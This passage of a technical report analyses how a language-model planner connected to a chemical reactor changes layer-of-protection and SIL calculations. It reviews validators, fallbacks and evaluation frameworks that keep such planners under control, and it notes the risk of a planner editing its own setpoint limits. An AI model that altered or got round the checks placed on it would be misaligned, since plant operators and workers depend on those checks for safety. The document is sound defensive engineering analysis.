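where $f_i$ is the frequency of initiating event $i$ and $\mathrm{PFD}_{ij}$ is the chance that layer $j$ fails to stop it. If the total is too high, the team adds a layer or improves one.

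Some teams skip the fifth step and design for the worst single cause, which can lead them to choose too low a SIL. In a fuel tank example from Chambers, who works for HSE, each of five causes alone requires a trip of SIL 1 at most, but together they require SIL 2.

Multiplying PFDs is valid only if the layers fail independently. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009) therefore requires each layer to be independent of the accident's cause and of the other layers. Each layer must also be auditable and able to prevent the accident by itself.

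### The tank with and without a planner

Suppose the company will accept the tank bursting once in 100,000 years, a target of 10⁻⁵ a year. The cooling fails once in ten years. The trip at 95 °C has its earlier PFD of 0.005, which came from 0.01 hidden failures a year and yearly tests. The relief valve has a PFD of 0.01. All these figures are illustrative, and a real study would need evidence for each. They give

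$$0.1 \times 0.005 \times 0.01 = 5 \times 10^{-6} \text{ a year}$$

which is half the target.

The company now connects a planner that can write the temperature and feed setpoints. Once a year, the planner sends a combination that would cause a runaway if nothing stopped it. This is a second initiating event, and it contributes

$$1 \times 0.005 \times 0.01 = 5 \times 10^{-5} \text{ a year}$$

The total is now 5.5 × 10⁻⁵, more than five times the target, although the trip and the relief valve work as well as they did before.

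One bad setpoint a year is a fairly demanding standard. A planner that reviews the tank every two hours, as Alhazmi's did in its routine checks, makes 4,380 decisions a year, and all but one would have to be harmless. Chambers calculates the frequency of human mistakes the same way. If an operator lines up the wrong tank once in 200 transfers and the site makes 50 transfers a year, the mistake happens 0.25 times a year on average.

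The planner might also prevent some demands, but even if it dealt with every cooling failure on this tank before the trip had to act, it would prevent only 0.1 demands a year. It would therefore have to cause less than one demand in ten years to make the tank safer. A plant with frequent upsets would have more to gain. An analyst using LOPA would count the planner's errors in full, but would count the demands it prevented only if it qualified as a protection layer.

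The calculation also assumes that the trip works as well against upsets caused by the planner as it does against lost cooling. If the planner has let unreacted material build up, closing the feed at 95 °C may come too late. In that case the trip's PFD is close to 1, and only the relief valve is left. One such event a year would give an accident frequency of 0.01 per year, a thousand times the target.

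### When demands come more than once a year

Suppose the planner causes twelve demands a year. Multiplying as before gives an incorrect value of 6 × 10⁻⁴ for the planner's share.

King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* uses an example to show why multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) gives wrong results when demands are frequent. A safety function fails once in 25 years and has a PFD of 0.02. With one demand in ten years, multiplication gives one accident in 500 years, which is reasonable. With 100 demands a year, it gives two accidents a year, which is impossible because an accident can happen only when the function has failed, and it fails only once in 25 years.

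The tank's trip breaks once in a hundred years. With a demand every month, one will almost certainly arrive before the next yearly test finds the fault. Nearly every failure of the trip therefore leaves the relief valve to stop a runaway, and the accident frequency is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-4} \text{ a year}$$

This is ten times the target. It includes all failures of the trip, whatever caused the demand, so it already covers the cooling failures. More demands would hardly raise it, as long as staff repair the trip before restarting the tank. If they restart the tank with the trip still broken, the relief valve has to act again the next month.

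For a simple function without redundancy, King gives an equation that covers both cases:

$$H = \lambda\left(1 - e^{-DT/2}\right)$$

Here $H$ is how often a demand arrives while the function is broken, $\lambda$ is the function's failure rate, $D$ is the number of demands a year and $T$ is the time between tests. A hidden failure lasts half the test interval on average, and the bracket is the chance that at least one demand arrives in that time. When demands are rare, the equation reduces to $D \times \lambda T/2$, the usual product of demand rate and PFD. When demands are frequent, the bracket approaches 1 and $H$ approaches $\lambda$.

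Under IEC 61511, a safety instrumented function is in low-demand mode if it has no more than one demand a year and in high-demand mode if it has more, according to Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*. Functions that keep the process safe as part of normal operation are in continuous mode.

The tank's trip faces 0.1 demands a year from cooling failures and one from the planner, which already puts it in high-demand mode. Engineers can then rate it by dangerous failures per hour. Its 0.01 dangerous failures a year are 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. Its PFD had put it in SIL 2, so its rating falls by one level although the trip itself has not changed.

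For high-demand functions, IEC 61511 allows either PFD or failures per hour and doesn't explain how to choose. At twelve demands a year, the company needs a PFD of about 0.00008 to meet the target, which means SIL 4 or testing the existing trip every six days. If it uses failures per hour instead, it needs about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is only SIL 2. Lundteigen and colleagues found that the PFD method could require as many as 359 tests a year for a gas flare. They consider such schedules unrealistic, partly because the tests would wear out the equipment. Frequent real trips would presumably wear it out too.

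Even so, the company would have to rebuild the tank's trip, because it has only one sensor and one valve. A SIL 2 function in high-demand mode must keep working after any single hardware fault, whichever measure the company uses.

King regards the mistaken use of multiplication as safe but expensive, because it leads companies to buy a higher safety integrity level (SIL) than they need. In five sets of functions from oil, gas, chemical and pharmaceutical plants, between 1% and 10% were in high-demand mode, which often surprised the assessors. A language-model planner could move more functions into high-demand mode after the assessment is over.

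### A fixed limit on the setpoints

A cheap extra layer is a rule in the PLC that rejects any setpoint outside a fixed range. It belongs to the BPCS, so the company can claim a risk reduction of at most 10, or a PFD of 0.1. With one bad setpoint a year, the planner's contribution falls to

$$1 \times 0.1 \times 0.005 \times 0.01 = 5 \times 10^{-6} \text{ a year}$$

Adding the cooling failures brings the total to exactly 10⁻⁵, so the tank just meets its target. The table gives the accident frequency for each case, calculated first by simple multiplication and then with the equation for frequent demands.

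| Case | Demands on the trip per year | By multiplication | With King's equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling failures only | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Planner, 1 bad setpoint a year | 1.1 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Planner, 12 a year | 12.1 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Planner, 1 a year, with limit | 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Planner, 12 a year, with limit | 1.3 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

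The limit is not enough if the planner sends twelve bad setpoints a year, and barely enough if it sends one. This calculation also leaves out the agitator, the temperature loop and the operators. Chambers typically finds three to five credible initiating events in a LOPA, so a full study of this tank would probably show that it exceeds the target.

The PFD of 0.1 also holds only if the planner cannot alter the limit. If the limits are in a file that the planner can edit, the error that produces a bad setpoint may also widen the permitted range. An engineer might also widen it on the planner's advice. Suppose the limit and the planner share a cause of failure in one case out of ten. The limit then fails in that case and in a tenth of the others, so its PFD rises from 0.1 to 0.19 and the total rises to 1.45 × 10⁻⁵.

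Even a limit that works perfectly does not stop dangerous combinations of values that are each permitted. If half of the planner's dangerous proposals are such combinations, the limit stops at most half of the dangerous proposals. To claim a PFD of 0.1, the company has to show that the limit stops nine out of ten dangerous proposals, which is much harder than showing that the PLC rejects a value above the limit.

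Some companies would give the limit no credit at all, because independence inside one system is so hard to demonstrate. When a failure in the BPCS starts the event, they ignore every other protection in the BPCS, which is the simplest approach that the Process Safety Leadership Group describes. The group also accepts a more detailed analysis, but only if the plant has formal access controls and trained, competent people make all programming changes. A plant that let a planner edit the PLC's program would not meet that condition.

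### What failure rate to assume

One bad setpoint a year was only an assumption, and a company doing a real LOPA needs a figure it can defend. For an ordinary BPCS, IEC 61511 doesn't let a company claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or 0.088 a year. This floor applies even if the plant's own records show a lower rate, because, as the Process Safety Leadership Group explains, companies often make small changes to a BPCS without the strict review that the standard requires for an SIS. The floor covers the whole control function, including any operator it relies on.

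The floor is the lowest failure rate a company may claim, and a planner's actual rate could be far higher. If a planner made a decision every two hours and one in a hundred were dangerous, it would cause about 44 demands a year. A company that used the floor as the planner's failure rate would calculate that the planner contributes 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, and that the tank meets its target without any limit on setpoints.

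Estimating the planner's error rate from operating experience takes a long time. After a year without a demand from the planner, the company could be 95% confident only that the true rate is below three a year. To show that the planner's rate is as low as the floor, it would need 34 years without a dangerous error. If the provider updated the model, the company would have to restart the count.

*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) lists typical figures of 0.01 for the failure of a control loop, 0.01 for a mistake by a trained person who is not under stress, and 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm. Language models have no accepted equivalent, and their errors are mostly systematic rather than random. In 2023, Wen described even controllers based on simpler machine learning as still on trial, because the process industries require such high reliability.

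Researchers have measured how often particular models make mistakes on particular tasks, but those rates do not apply to a new plant or prompt. A planner's errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a planner that misreads a fouled cooling jacket once will probably misread it again.

The company can work around the missing figure by designing the trip for high-demand mode. The accident frequency cannot exceed the trip's failure rate times the relief valve's PFD, so the company can assume that the planner sends bad setpoints constantly. The trip would then need to have no more than 0.001 dangerous failures a year, a tenth of the present rate. With a second sensor, logic solver and valve in parallel, the combined rate would be about 0.0011 a year, just above the target, if 10% of failures disabled both sets. This costs more than a setpoint limit and would cause more false trips, but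 nobody has to guess how reliable a language model is.

The approach works only for upsets that the trip can stop, and it doesn't cover deliberate attacks. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) extends the method by counting security failures of the BPCS as well as physical ones. It still needs a frequency for each security failure, and de Salis's objection that there is too little data to estimate one applies here too. The trip's average PFD would also be misleading, because an attacker could wait until the trip is bypassed, when its PFD is 1.

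### Operators who ask the planner

The alarm at 88 °C can also count as a layer, together with its sensor, an operator who works out what to do, and a valve or pump to do it with. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, if a company claims a risk reduction of more than 10 for such an alarm, the alarm and the operator become part of an SIS and have to meet IEC 61511. If it claims 10 or less, the alarm still needs more training, testing and documentation than an ordinary one.

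With a PFD of 0.1, the alarm would reduce the contribution of cooling failures from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. But an assessor might reject the claim because the operator has less than five minutes to respond. For upsets that the planner causes, the company can count either the alarm or the setpoint limit, but not both.

Early layer of protection analysis (LOPA) studies after Buncefield often overestimated how reliable operators were. HSE found that some used human error figures that were too optimistic and some counted the same operator's work twice. The Process Safety Leadership Group responded with guidance for people who fill fuel tanks. If an operator's mistake starts the event, the simplest assumption is that the same operator will not respond correctly to the alarm. A second person's check has no value if it uses the same faulty information.

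Both points apply to a planner that advises the operator. If the planner raised the feed because it misjudged the temperature sensor, its explanation of the 88 °C alarm will probably contain the same mistake. If the operator relies on that explanation, the alarm's PFD is close to 1. Had the company relied on the alarm instead of a setpoint limit, the planner's contribution would go back up to 5 × 10⁻⁵.

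The alarm also becomes less reliable against events that the planner did not cause. If the planner misreads one cooling failure in five and the operator always follows its advice, the PFD rises from 0.1 to 0.28. A good planner could make the operator faster and more accurate, but the cap of 10 on the claimed risk reduction would still apply. The Process Safety Leadership Group treats software aids as part of the operator's reliability, and warns companies to look for cases where operators have come to depend on them.

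Having an operator approve the planner's setpoints raises the same problem. If the operator sees only the planner's summary, the risk calculation should not assume that approval reduces the number of bad setpoints. In Chambers's fuel tank example, a second operator's check does count as a layer with a PFD of 0.1. That operator measures the level by separate means, at set times, and can trip the transfer without asking anyone.

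The company could write down a fixed response to the tank's 88 °C alarm, such as cutting the feed to a stated rate, and have the operator carry it out before consulting the planner. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* already says every alarm should have a defined response. The Process Safety Leadership Group also wants companies to test people in a way comparable to a functional test of hardware. A suitable test here would be a drill in which the planner gives a confident but wrong explanation. If operators cut the feed in time in all of 30 such drills, the company could claim a PFD of 0.1 with about 95% confidence.

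## Software checks between the model and the controller

The fixed range on the tank's setpoints is a simple validator, meaning software that accepts or rejects a planner's proposed action before it reaches a controller. It rejects a setpoint of 120 °C, but not a dangerous combination of permitted values. Researchers have built validators that check far more than a range, and many return a reason for each rejection so that the model can try again.

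### Propose, check, try again

An early version of this loop came from Vyas and Mercangöz, in *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*, with an operator agent that proposes actions, a validator and a "reprompter" that asks for a better proposal. Vyas and colleagues have since written the loop in a general form. Software first assembles the prompt:

$$p_t = \Phi\big(x_t,\; f_t,\; R(\mathcal{K}, x_t, f_t),\; h_t\big)$$

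Here $x_t$ is the state of the plant at time $t$, such as its temperatures, flows and valve positions, and $f_t$ is the fault that a separate detection system has reported. $\mathcal{K}$ is a database of plant knowledge drawn from piping diagrams, interlock lists and operating limits, and $R$ retrieves the parts relevant to this fault. The history $h_t$ contains the reasons for earlier rejections, so it is empty on the first attempt. $\Phi$ combines all of this into one text.

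Next, the model produces a proposal, $\hat{a}_t$:

$$\hat{a}_t \sim \pi(a \mid p_t)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid p_t)$ is the chance that the model proposes action $a$ when it receives this prompt, and the symbol $\sim$ marks a random draw. The proposal has to come from the set of actions the plant allows at this level, for example a choice of operating mode or a setpoint within a range. The model has to fill in a fixed format, which lets ordinary software read the proposal. The last step is the check:

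$$z_t = V(x_t,\; \hat{a}_t,\; \mathcal{K},\; \mathcal{M})$$

$V$ is the validator, and $\mathcal{M}$ describes how the plant responds, either as a set of permitted steps or as a simulator. If the verdict $z_t$ is "accept", the action goes to the controller. Otherwise, software adds the reason for the rejection to $h_t$ and the model tries again. If the attempts run out, an engineered fallback takes over.

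Suppose the tank's jacket is fouled and the cooling valve is already fully open. The model proposes lowering the temperature setpoint from 80 to 77 °C. The value is within the range, but the simulator predicts that the temperature will keep rising because the valve cannot open any further. The software rejects the command and reports that the tank will pass 88 °C in 20 minutes with the cooling valve at 100%. On the second attempt, the model proposes cutting the feed by a fifth, the simulated temperature settles, and the command passes. If the model had kept proposing more cooling, the PLC would eventually have cut the feed to a rate that engineers had chosen in advance.

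Vyas and colleagues expect the model to produce an acceptable proposal much sooner when a rejection names the limit, the size of the breach and the actuator than when it is a bare "no". They would end the loop when the model keeps making the same kind of mistake, rather than after a fixed number of attempts. They think industrial use requires a log of every proposal, its context, the verdict and the outcome.

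### Rules or a simulator

The validator in this loop can apply rules, run a simulation, or do both.

| | Rule-based | Simulation-based |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Compares the proposal with equipment lists, limits and permitted steps | Copies the plant's state into a simulator and runs the proposal forward |
| Catches | An invented valve, a forbidden step, a value out of range | A target the cooling cannot hold, a recovery that takes too long |
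| Cost | Almost nothing, so many retries are affordable | Most of the time spent on each attempt, so few are |
| Misses | How the process will respond over time | Anything the simulator leaves out or that happens after the simulation ends |

Rules are suited to checking a choice of operating mode, and a simulator is suited to checking changes to setpoints. Many real faults require a new mode followed by new setpoints, so the loop has to record which check rejected the proposal. Otherwise, the model may abandon a correct mode because of a bad setpoint. For slow changes, Vyas and colleagues also compare the plant's actual response with the predicted one while the change is under way.

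*From Detection to Action* acknowledges that a simulator can check proposals only against faults somebody has modelled. This weakens part of the case for using a language model, whose promised advantage is in handling faults that nobody anticipated. If the tank's simulator assumes a clean jacket, it will approve a feed rate that a fouled jacket can't handle. The study suggests allowing for uncertainty, for instance by using ranges instead of single values. The tank's validator could repeat each simulation with between 50% and 100% of the normal heat transfer and accept a proposal only if every run stayed within limits. That takes longer and will reject some good proposals.

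### Half an hour ahead on the distillation column

Rosenthal built a validator, or gate, for the simulated column whose purity targets a language model could change every five minutes. For each proposal, the gate copied the column's state, simulated the next 30 minutes and checked nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuators. If the simulation broke a limit, the gate blocked the proposal and kept the last target it had accepted. It also blocked the proposal if the simulation failed to run.

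The gate limited the failure in which the model kept lowering its target to match the drifting product. At the operating point most prone to this failure, the accumulated error in the worst runs fell from 11.5 to 0.8. But the gate let the drift begin, because each early proposal led to a stable half hour within all limits. The danger came from the series of targets, which the gate never simulated. By the time the gate started blocking proposals, the last accepted target had already drifted. In one case the model then tried to return to the original specification, and the gate rejected that too because the simulation predicted a negative flow.

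The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, and 534 of those blocks arose from how its upper limit was set rather than from bad proposals. The limit was 99%, the same as the specified purity, so ordinary control violated it by overshooting the target by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In 221 cases, the gate blocked the specification and replaced it with the same specification. At one operating point with a low feed, it rejected the specification in the first cycle, when there was no earlier target to fall back on, and all 50 runs stopped there. A small margin between the target and the limit would probably have avoided most of these problems. Still, the gate replaced 318 off-specification proposals, and in some scenarios the column performed better with it than without.

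Rosenthal also reports that the gate detected 100% of violations, but explains that the figure means little because unsafe proposals were defined using the gate's own simulation and limits. The test could only confirm that the log was consistent.

### How often a retry helps

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, tested retries on an abstract planning task. They generated random diagrams of operating states, 20 at each of ten sizes, from 4 states to 25 states with 300 permitted transitions. The model had to find a route from a fault state to normal operation, and a checker verified whether each step was permitted. The model had up to five retries.

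GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route, and their first attempt was valid in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on diagram size. A Llama model with about 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a desktop computer, succeeded in only 30% of cases on the two largest sizes. It often proposed a route that the checker had already rejected, despite instructions in the prompt not to. An ordinary search algorithm solves this problem exactly and almost instantly, so the test shows more about how models respond to rejection than about whether a plant needs a language model to find routes.

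In a second test, a model set the power of two heaters to hold their average temperature at a target while a fan cooled one of them. One check tested whether the average would move closer to the target, and another tested whether the power was within its limits. In simulation, the best-performing model, GPT-3.5, had about three times the average error of a conventional controller. The models made some mistakes in basic physics, such as ignoring heat losses. In one comparison, the model's calculated temperature for 30 seconds ahead was 3.3 degrees too high, which makes it a poor basis for approving a command.

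On the physical rig, the heaters kept running while the model revised its answer. By the time it retried, the temperatures no longer matched the expected values it had been given, which led to more retries. Decisions took 34 seconds on average, compared with 12 in simulation. The same could happen on the tank during a cooling failure, so software should read the plant's state again before each attempt and once more before sending the command.

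The two tests also departed from the safe design that Vyas and Mercangöz describe, in which a conservative fallback or a human takes over when retries run out. In the planning task, the software kept the last route even if it was invalid. On the heaters, it applied the best proposal so far. That is harmless on a laboratory bench, but in a plant it would let a proposal that failed every check reach the equipment.

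*From Detection to Action* used a real fallback and counted every run that needed it as a failure. Its first simulated plant had three tanks that emptied into a fourth through a main pump or a bypass pump. The monitoring system identified the fault for the models, which then chose a route and switched on the pumps and valves for it. The test covered five faults, with ten runs for each.

GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 of these runs, and GPT-4o-mini in 41. (The study's totals are 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, but the listed faults account for only 50 runs per model.) GPT-4o-mini never left out a needed pump or valve, but it sometimes switched on the degraded main pump as well as the bypass. When a sensor failed, it sometimes used the bypass although the main route still worked. Retries corrected fewer than half of the runs that went wrong with these two faults.

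The second plant was a stirred reactor like the tank in this report, again with ten runs per fault and a limit of five retries:

| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fouled cooling surface | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Degraded outlet pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With the stuck valve, GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two retries to find safe setpoints. GPT-4o-mini never recovered when its first proposal failed. The study concludes that retries correct occasional slips but not a mistaken understanding of the fault. A run took about 50 seconds on average, which would fit within the few minutes between the tank's alarm and its trip.

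A failure in this study means that the fallback had to act, not that the reactor became unsafe. The results therefore measure how useful the model was. They also come from small samples and a single group of researchers, whose members worked on the loop's design, the two-heater test and ADMITBench.

### Checking against the piping diagram

An invented valve is easy to catch if the validator has a machine-readable piping diagram. Schall (2026), in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, built such a check into a system where the language model only observes the plant and makes proposals. Conventional software decides whether to carry them out. The validator treats the diagram as a network of connected equipment and checks four things:

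- whether the named item exists
- whether anything can actually operate it
- whether the proposal agrees with the position the item takes when it loses power or air
- what the action would affect downstream

It also has a list of forbidden actions for each scenario. On the tank, these checks would reject an order to open the temperature sensor, which exists but cannot open. They would also reject an order to raise the feed while the agitator is stopped, if someone had put that action on the list.

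Schall tested the validator with 43 crafted proposals, and it caught every fault it was designed to cover. In 50 runs with real language models, the share of unsafe proposals ranged from 10% to 70% depending on the scenario, and the validator again caught every one in the covered categories. Three of the five synthetic scenarios came from the Tennessee Eastman process, and the other two were a polymer reactor and a dryer.

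The 70% figure is a good argument for having a validator. The perfect score is less impressive, because a correct rule that forbids an action will always reject it if the proposal names the action in the expected way. The score doesn't measure how many dangerous proposals fall outside the rules. A count of missed faults also doesn't measure how many good proposals the validator rejects, and those rejections would matter a great deal to an operator during a process upset.

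### One command, two correct answers

A second language model could serve as the validator and judge proposals that no rule covers. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) tested how well language models do this job. Their main finding concerns the information the model receives.

On a machine with a light curtain, the command "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" should be allowed if the curtain is clear and everything else is in order, but denied if someone's arm is blocking the beams. A model that receives only the command has the same input in both cases, so a fixed answer will be wrong in one of them.

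Random answers don't help. If the model says "allow" with probability $q$, it is right in the first case with probability $q$ and in the second with probability $1-q$. The expected number of correct answers is therefore

$$q + (1-q) = 1$$

out of two, whatever the value of $q$. Adding the machine's rules does not solve the problem either. The model may now know that an interrupted curtain requires zero speed, but it still doesn't know whether the curtain is interrupted. Only the curtain's current state settles the question.

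The researchers built 15 such pairs from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door, and counted a pair as correct only when a model answered both halves correctly. They tested four open models that were small by current standards. The table shows how many pairs each model got right.

| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
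| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The isolated successes without machine state came from random variation between repeated answers. To check that the models were using the state, the researchers swapped the two states within each pair, which reversed the correct answers. The models then got 14, 11, 4 and 1 pairs right, much as before. Llama 3.1 denied nearly everything regardless of the state.

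When the models received only the command, without rules or machine state, Mistral 7B allowed everything and Mistral Small denied everything, so neither could distinguish a clear light curtain from a blocked one. Ordinary accuracy would have hidden this failure, because 33 of the 50 test cases were unsafe, which gave Mistral Small a score of 66% and Mistral 7B 34%.

Taukoor and colleagues also tested two commercial-style safety filters, which flag harmful text. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose danger depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12, but also 26 of 49 commands that were harmless under normal conditions. Such a filter can stop someone who openly asks to defeat a guard, but it cannot judge whether a polite request to start a machine is dangerous.

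A plain program that applied the rules to the machine's state got all 15 pairs right. The researchers point out that this test was circular, because the same rules had supplied the correct answers. They recommend that the final check use the rules together with machine state from a trusted source.

Larger, more recent models would probably do better when given the state, but they could not do better without it, because reasoning cannot recover a value that is missing from the input. The GPT-4o-mini and Llama results above also come from older models, and Alhazmi's tests of newer ones had far fewer failures.

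The test used values that were complete and current. On a real machine, the curtain could be clear when the validator reads it and blocked half a second later, when the command reaches the controller. The curtain's own interlock still stops the machine in that case. Taukoor and colleagues insist on keeping independent interlocks.

### A fallback that is known to work

Engineers had to supervise untrusted controllers long before language models existed. The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one. A trusted decision module lets the complex controller run only while the simple one could still take over safely. Misra and colleagues point to a later version, Black-Box Simplex, which uses run-time checks and requires no knowledge of the complex controller's internals.

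This asks for more than a simulation of the proposal. Let $S$ be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the tank below 95 °C. If the next decision comes after a delay $\Delta$, the module should allow a command only if

$$x_{t+\Delta} \in S$$

If a planner raises the feed while the tank is running cool, much of the extra reactant does not react yet. The temperature stays at 78 °C, and a short simulation might show no problem. But after ten minutes, the tank could contain so much unreacted material that cutting the feed would no longer prevent a runaway. The state would then be outside $S$, so the module would have to reject the command before that point.

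Rosenthal places the column's gate in the same tradition, but the gate fell back on the last accepted target, which nobody had shown to be safe. For the tank, a better fallback would be a fixed low feed and a setpoint of 80 °C, a combination that engineers have checked against the worst cooling they expect. The PLC should switch to this fallback on its own if the planner and the validator both stop responding. $S$ is difficult to calculate because that takes a good model of the reaction and a realistic estimate of how badly the jacket may be fouled.

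NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has addressed where the check belongs in the plant's network. Its Open Architecture separates the core control system from newer software for monitoring and optimisation, which receives data through a one-way channel. The optimisation software never writes to a controller directly, because any change must go as a request through a separate function, called verification of request, which checks it before the control system acts on it.

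NAMUR designed this architecture for optimisation software in general, and it fits a language-model planner fairly well. It would let a company connect a planner without giving it a login on the control network. The architecture does not specify which rules a language model's requests should have to pass, so a company would still need the checks described above. The company should also run those checks on equipment that the planner cannot reach, so that the planner cannot edit them.

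### Gates that a good score cannot offset

ADMITBench, Misra and colleagues' framework for limiting a model to one of three levels of authority, applies similar checks before a company connects the model to anything. The model receives a test case and returns a structured record with its proposed action, diagnosis and evidence. The record must then pass five gates. The last column gives examples of the gates applied to the tank.

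| Gate | What it checks | A proposal that fails |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and refers to real items | It names a second cooling valve that the tank does not have |
| T1 | The evidence is valid and current | It relies on a temperature reading that froze ten minutes ago |
| T2 | The proposal addresses the hazard or refers the decision upward | It treats a possible runaway as a product-quality problem |
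| T3 | The model's authority and the plant's procedures permit the action | An advisory model issues an order to change the feed |
| T4 | The physical consequences stay acceptable for long enough | It raises the cold feed, which cools the tank briefly and then heats it |

A record that fails any of these gates gets no score. An ordinary average would give 80% to a model that passed four gates and failed the fifth, which might look better than a cautious model with a dull explanation. The plant's profile sets how far ahead T4 looks, so a model cannot pass by choosing a period that ends before the tank heats up. T5 ranks the records that pass by usefulness, and T6 stores the information a reviewer needs to reconstruct the judgement.

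The gates use fixed rules and simulations rather than another language model. This makes their verdicts repeatable, but people write the rules, and a missing procedure can produce the same wrong verdict every time. The August 2026 release covers one reactor and one distillation column, and its developers list evaluations of actual models as future work. They state that the framework does not replace LOPA or SIL verification. The framework tests models but does not safeguard a running plant, so a model that passes still needs a validator in operation.

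### Why a validator is not an interlock

A validator checks the planner's proposals against limits, while the tank's trip checks the condition of the tank itself, although a diagram can make them look like two layers of the same kind. If the cooling pump fails while the planner is idle, the validator has nothing to check, and the tank heats up. Even when the validator rejects a proposal, the previous setpoint stays in force, and that setpoint may be causing the problem.

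A validator also has a harder task than the trip, which closes the feed at 95 °C whether the heat comes from a bad setpoint, a fouled jacket or an error nobody anticipated. The validator has to predict that a proposal will lead to 95 °C, which it can do only for the faults and combinations of faults that someone has encoded. Interlocks miss hazards too, but one temperature measurement at the tank covers many causes of overheating.

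Another weakness of the loop is that the prompt and the validator both use $x_t$ and $\mathcal{K}$ as inputs. If the control system's temperature sensor reads 8 degrees low, the model and the simulator will both start from the wrong temperature. If the database gives the cooling valve twice its real capacity, the model may propose too much feed and the validator will approve it. The trip has its own sensor and doesn't use the database. The planner and validator may also share a server, a network connection or an administrator's password, so one failure or one intruder could affect both.

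None of the validators in these studies has a certified probability of failure on demand (PFD). Schall's 43 proposals come closest to a reliability test, but even if all of them had been dangerous and typical of a plant, 43 successes would show with 95% confidence only that the validator misses fewer than about 7% of such proposals. The validator's PFD in a plant would also have to account for stale data, server failures and mistakes in the rules. The modest credit that IEC 61511 allows a control layer is easier to justify for a fixed limit in the PLC, because an engineer can read and test the rule.

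Supporters can reply that a validator is useful even if it isn't an interlock. Every dangerous setpoint it rejects is one demand fewer on the SIS. In the earlier example of a planner that makes one dangerous decision in a hundred, the trip would receive about 44 demands a year. A validator that caught nine in ten would cut this to about four. The plant would have fewer shutdowns and restarts, and the feed valve would wear out more slowly. Vyas and colleagues take this position. Their validator passes or blocks each proposal, while the existing interlocks and safety systems stay in place underneath.

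That reply is convincing as long as the company doesn't relax the trip because the validator seems to work. Four demands a year still put the trip in high-demand mode, so it would have to meet the same requirements as without the validator. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because a strong model may leave the validator little to prevent, as Alhazmi's runs without checks suggest.

A badly designed validator can even add demands on the interlock. If it rejects a necessary feed cut during a cooling failure, perhaps because the simulator predicts an off-specification product, the tank will continue toward its trip point. Engineers could reduce this risk by approving a few protective actions in advance, such as the fixed low feed, and allowing them without a new simulation.

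The log of rejected proposals may be as useful as the rejections themselves. A company that has no error rate for its planner could start by counting how often the validator stops something dangerous, ideally during a trial in which the planner's output isn't sent to the controller. Someone would first have to review the rejections by hand. Rosenthal's gate blocked almost a third of all proposals, which would have suggested that the planner often proposed dangerous actions, but the main cause was a limit in the wrong place.

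## What trials on real equipment have shown

Most of the results so far come from simulated plants. Working with real equipment also means dealing with worn pumps, noisy sensors and people who phrase their requests badly. Three published trials connected a language model to real equipment and gave it very different amounts of authority.

| | Beverage plant | Spray-coating machine | Modular production system |
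|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Working factory | Industrial machine with a robot arm | University laboratory |
| Model's job | Answer operators' questions | Turn spoken requests into settings and actions | Plan tasks and choose commands |
| Could it write? | No | Yes | Yes, through a digital twin |
| Between model and equipment | Read-only access | No safety check described | The digital twin, and people watching |
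| Extent | Six months, 24 cleaning runs | A demonstration, with no running time given | 50 planned tasks and 100 test cases |

### Six months beside a cleaning system

Drinks factories clean their tanks and pipes without dismantling them, a process called clean-in-place. They pump an alkaline solution, a sanitiser and rinse water through the equipment in a fixed order. At the VivaWild Beverages plant, PLCs run this sequence. In *Hybrid AI and LLM-Enabled Agent-Based Real-Time Decision Support Architecture*, González-Potes, Martínez-Castro and colleagues (2026) describe adding a language model without changing the PLCs' control logic.

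The model is a version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a computer at the plant. A conventional program compares temperature, flow and conductivity with the limits for the current stage, labels the process normal, warning or critical, and turns numbers into phrases such as "flow: slightly low". The model receives a short summary instead of the raw sensor readings, and operators can ask it questions such as why the flow is lower than usual. If a question has an exact answer, such as the time left in a stage, the software looks it up without using the model.

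The model cannot start a pump or change a recipe. The conventional program raises the alarms and, by design, can also send the PLC an emergency stop. A wrong answer from the model therefore cannot silence an alarm, though it could lead an operator to ignore one.

The researchers analysed three of the 24 cleaning runs that the system monitored. One was normal, one produced occasional warnings, and one had lasting problems with flow and temperature. In the alkaline wash, the process stayed within its limits for all of the first run, 75% of the second and almost none of the third. These figures describe the plant rather than the AI, because the PLCs still controlled the process. The program's labels agreed with the limits about 98% of the time in that stage, but this mostly shows that one set of rules matches another.

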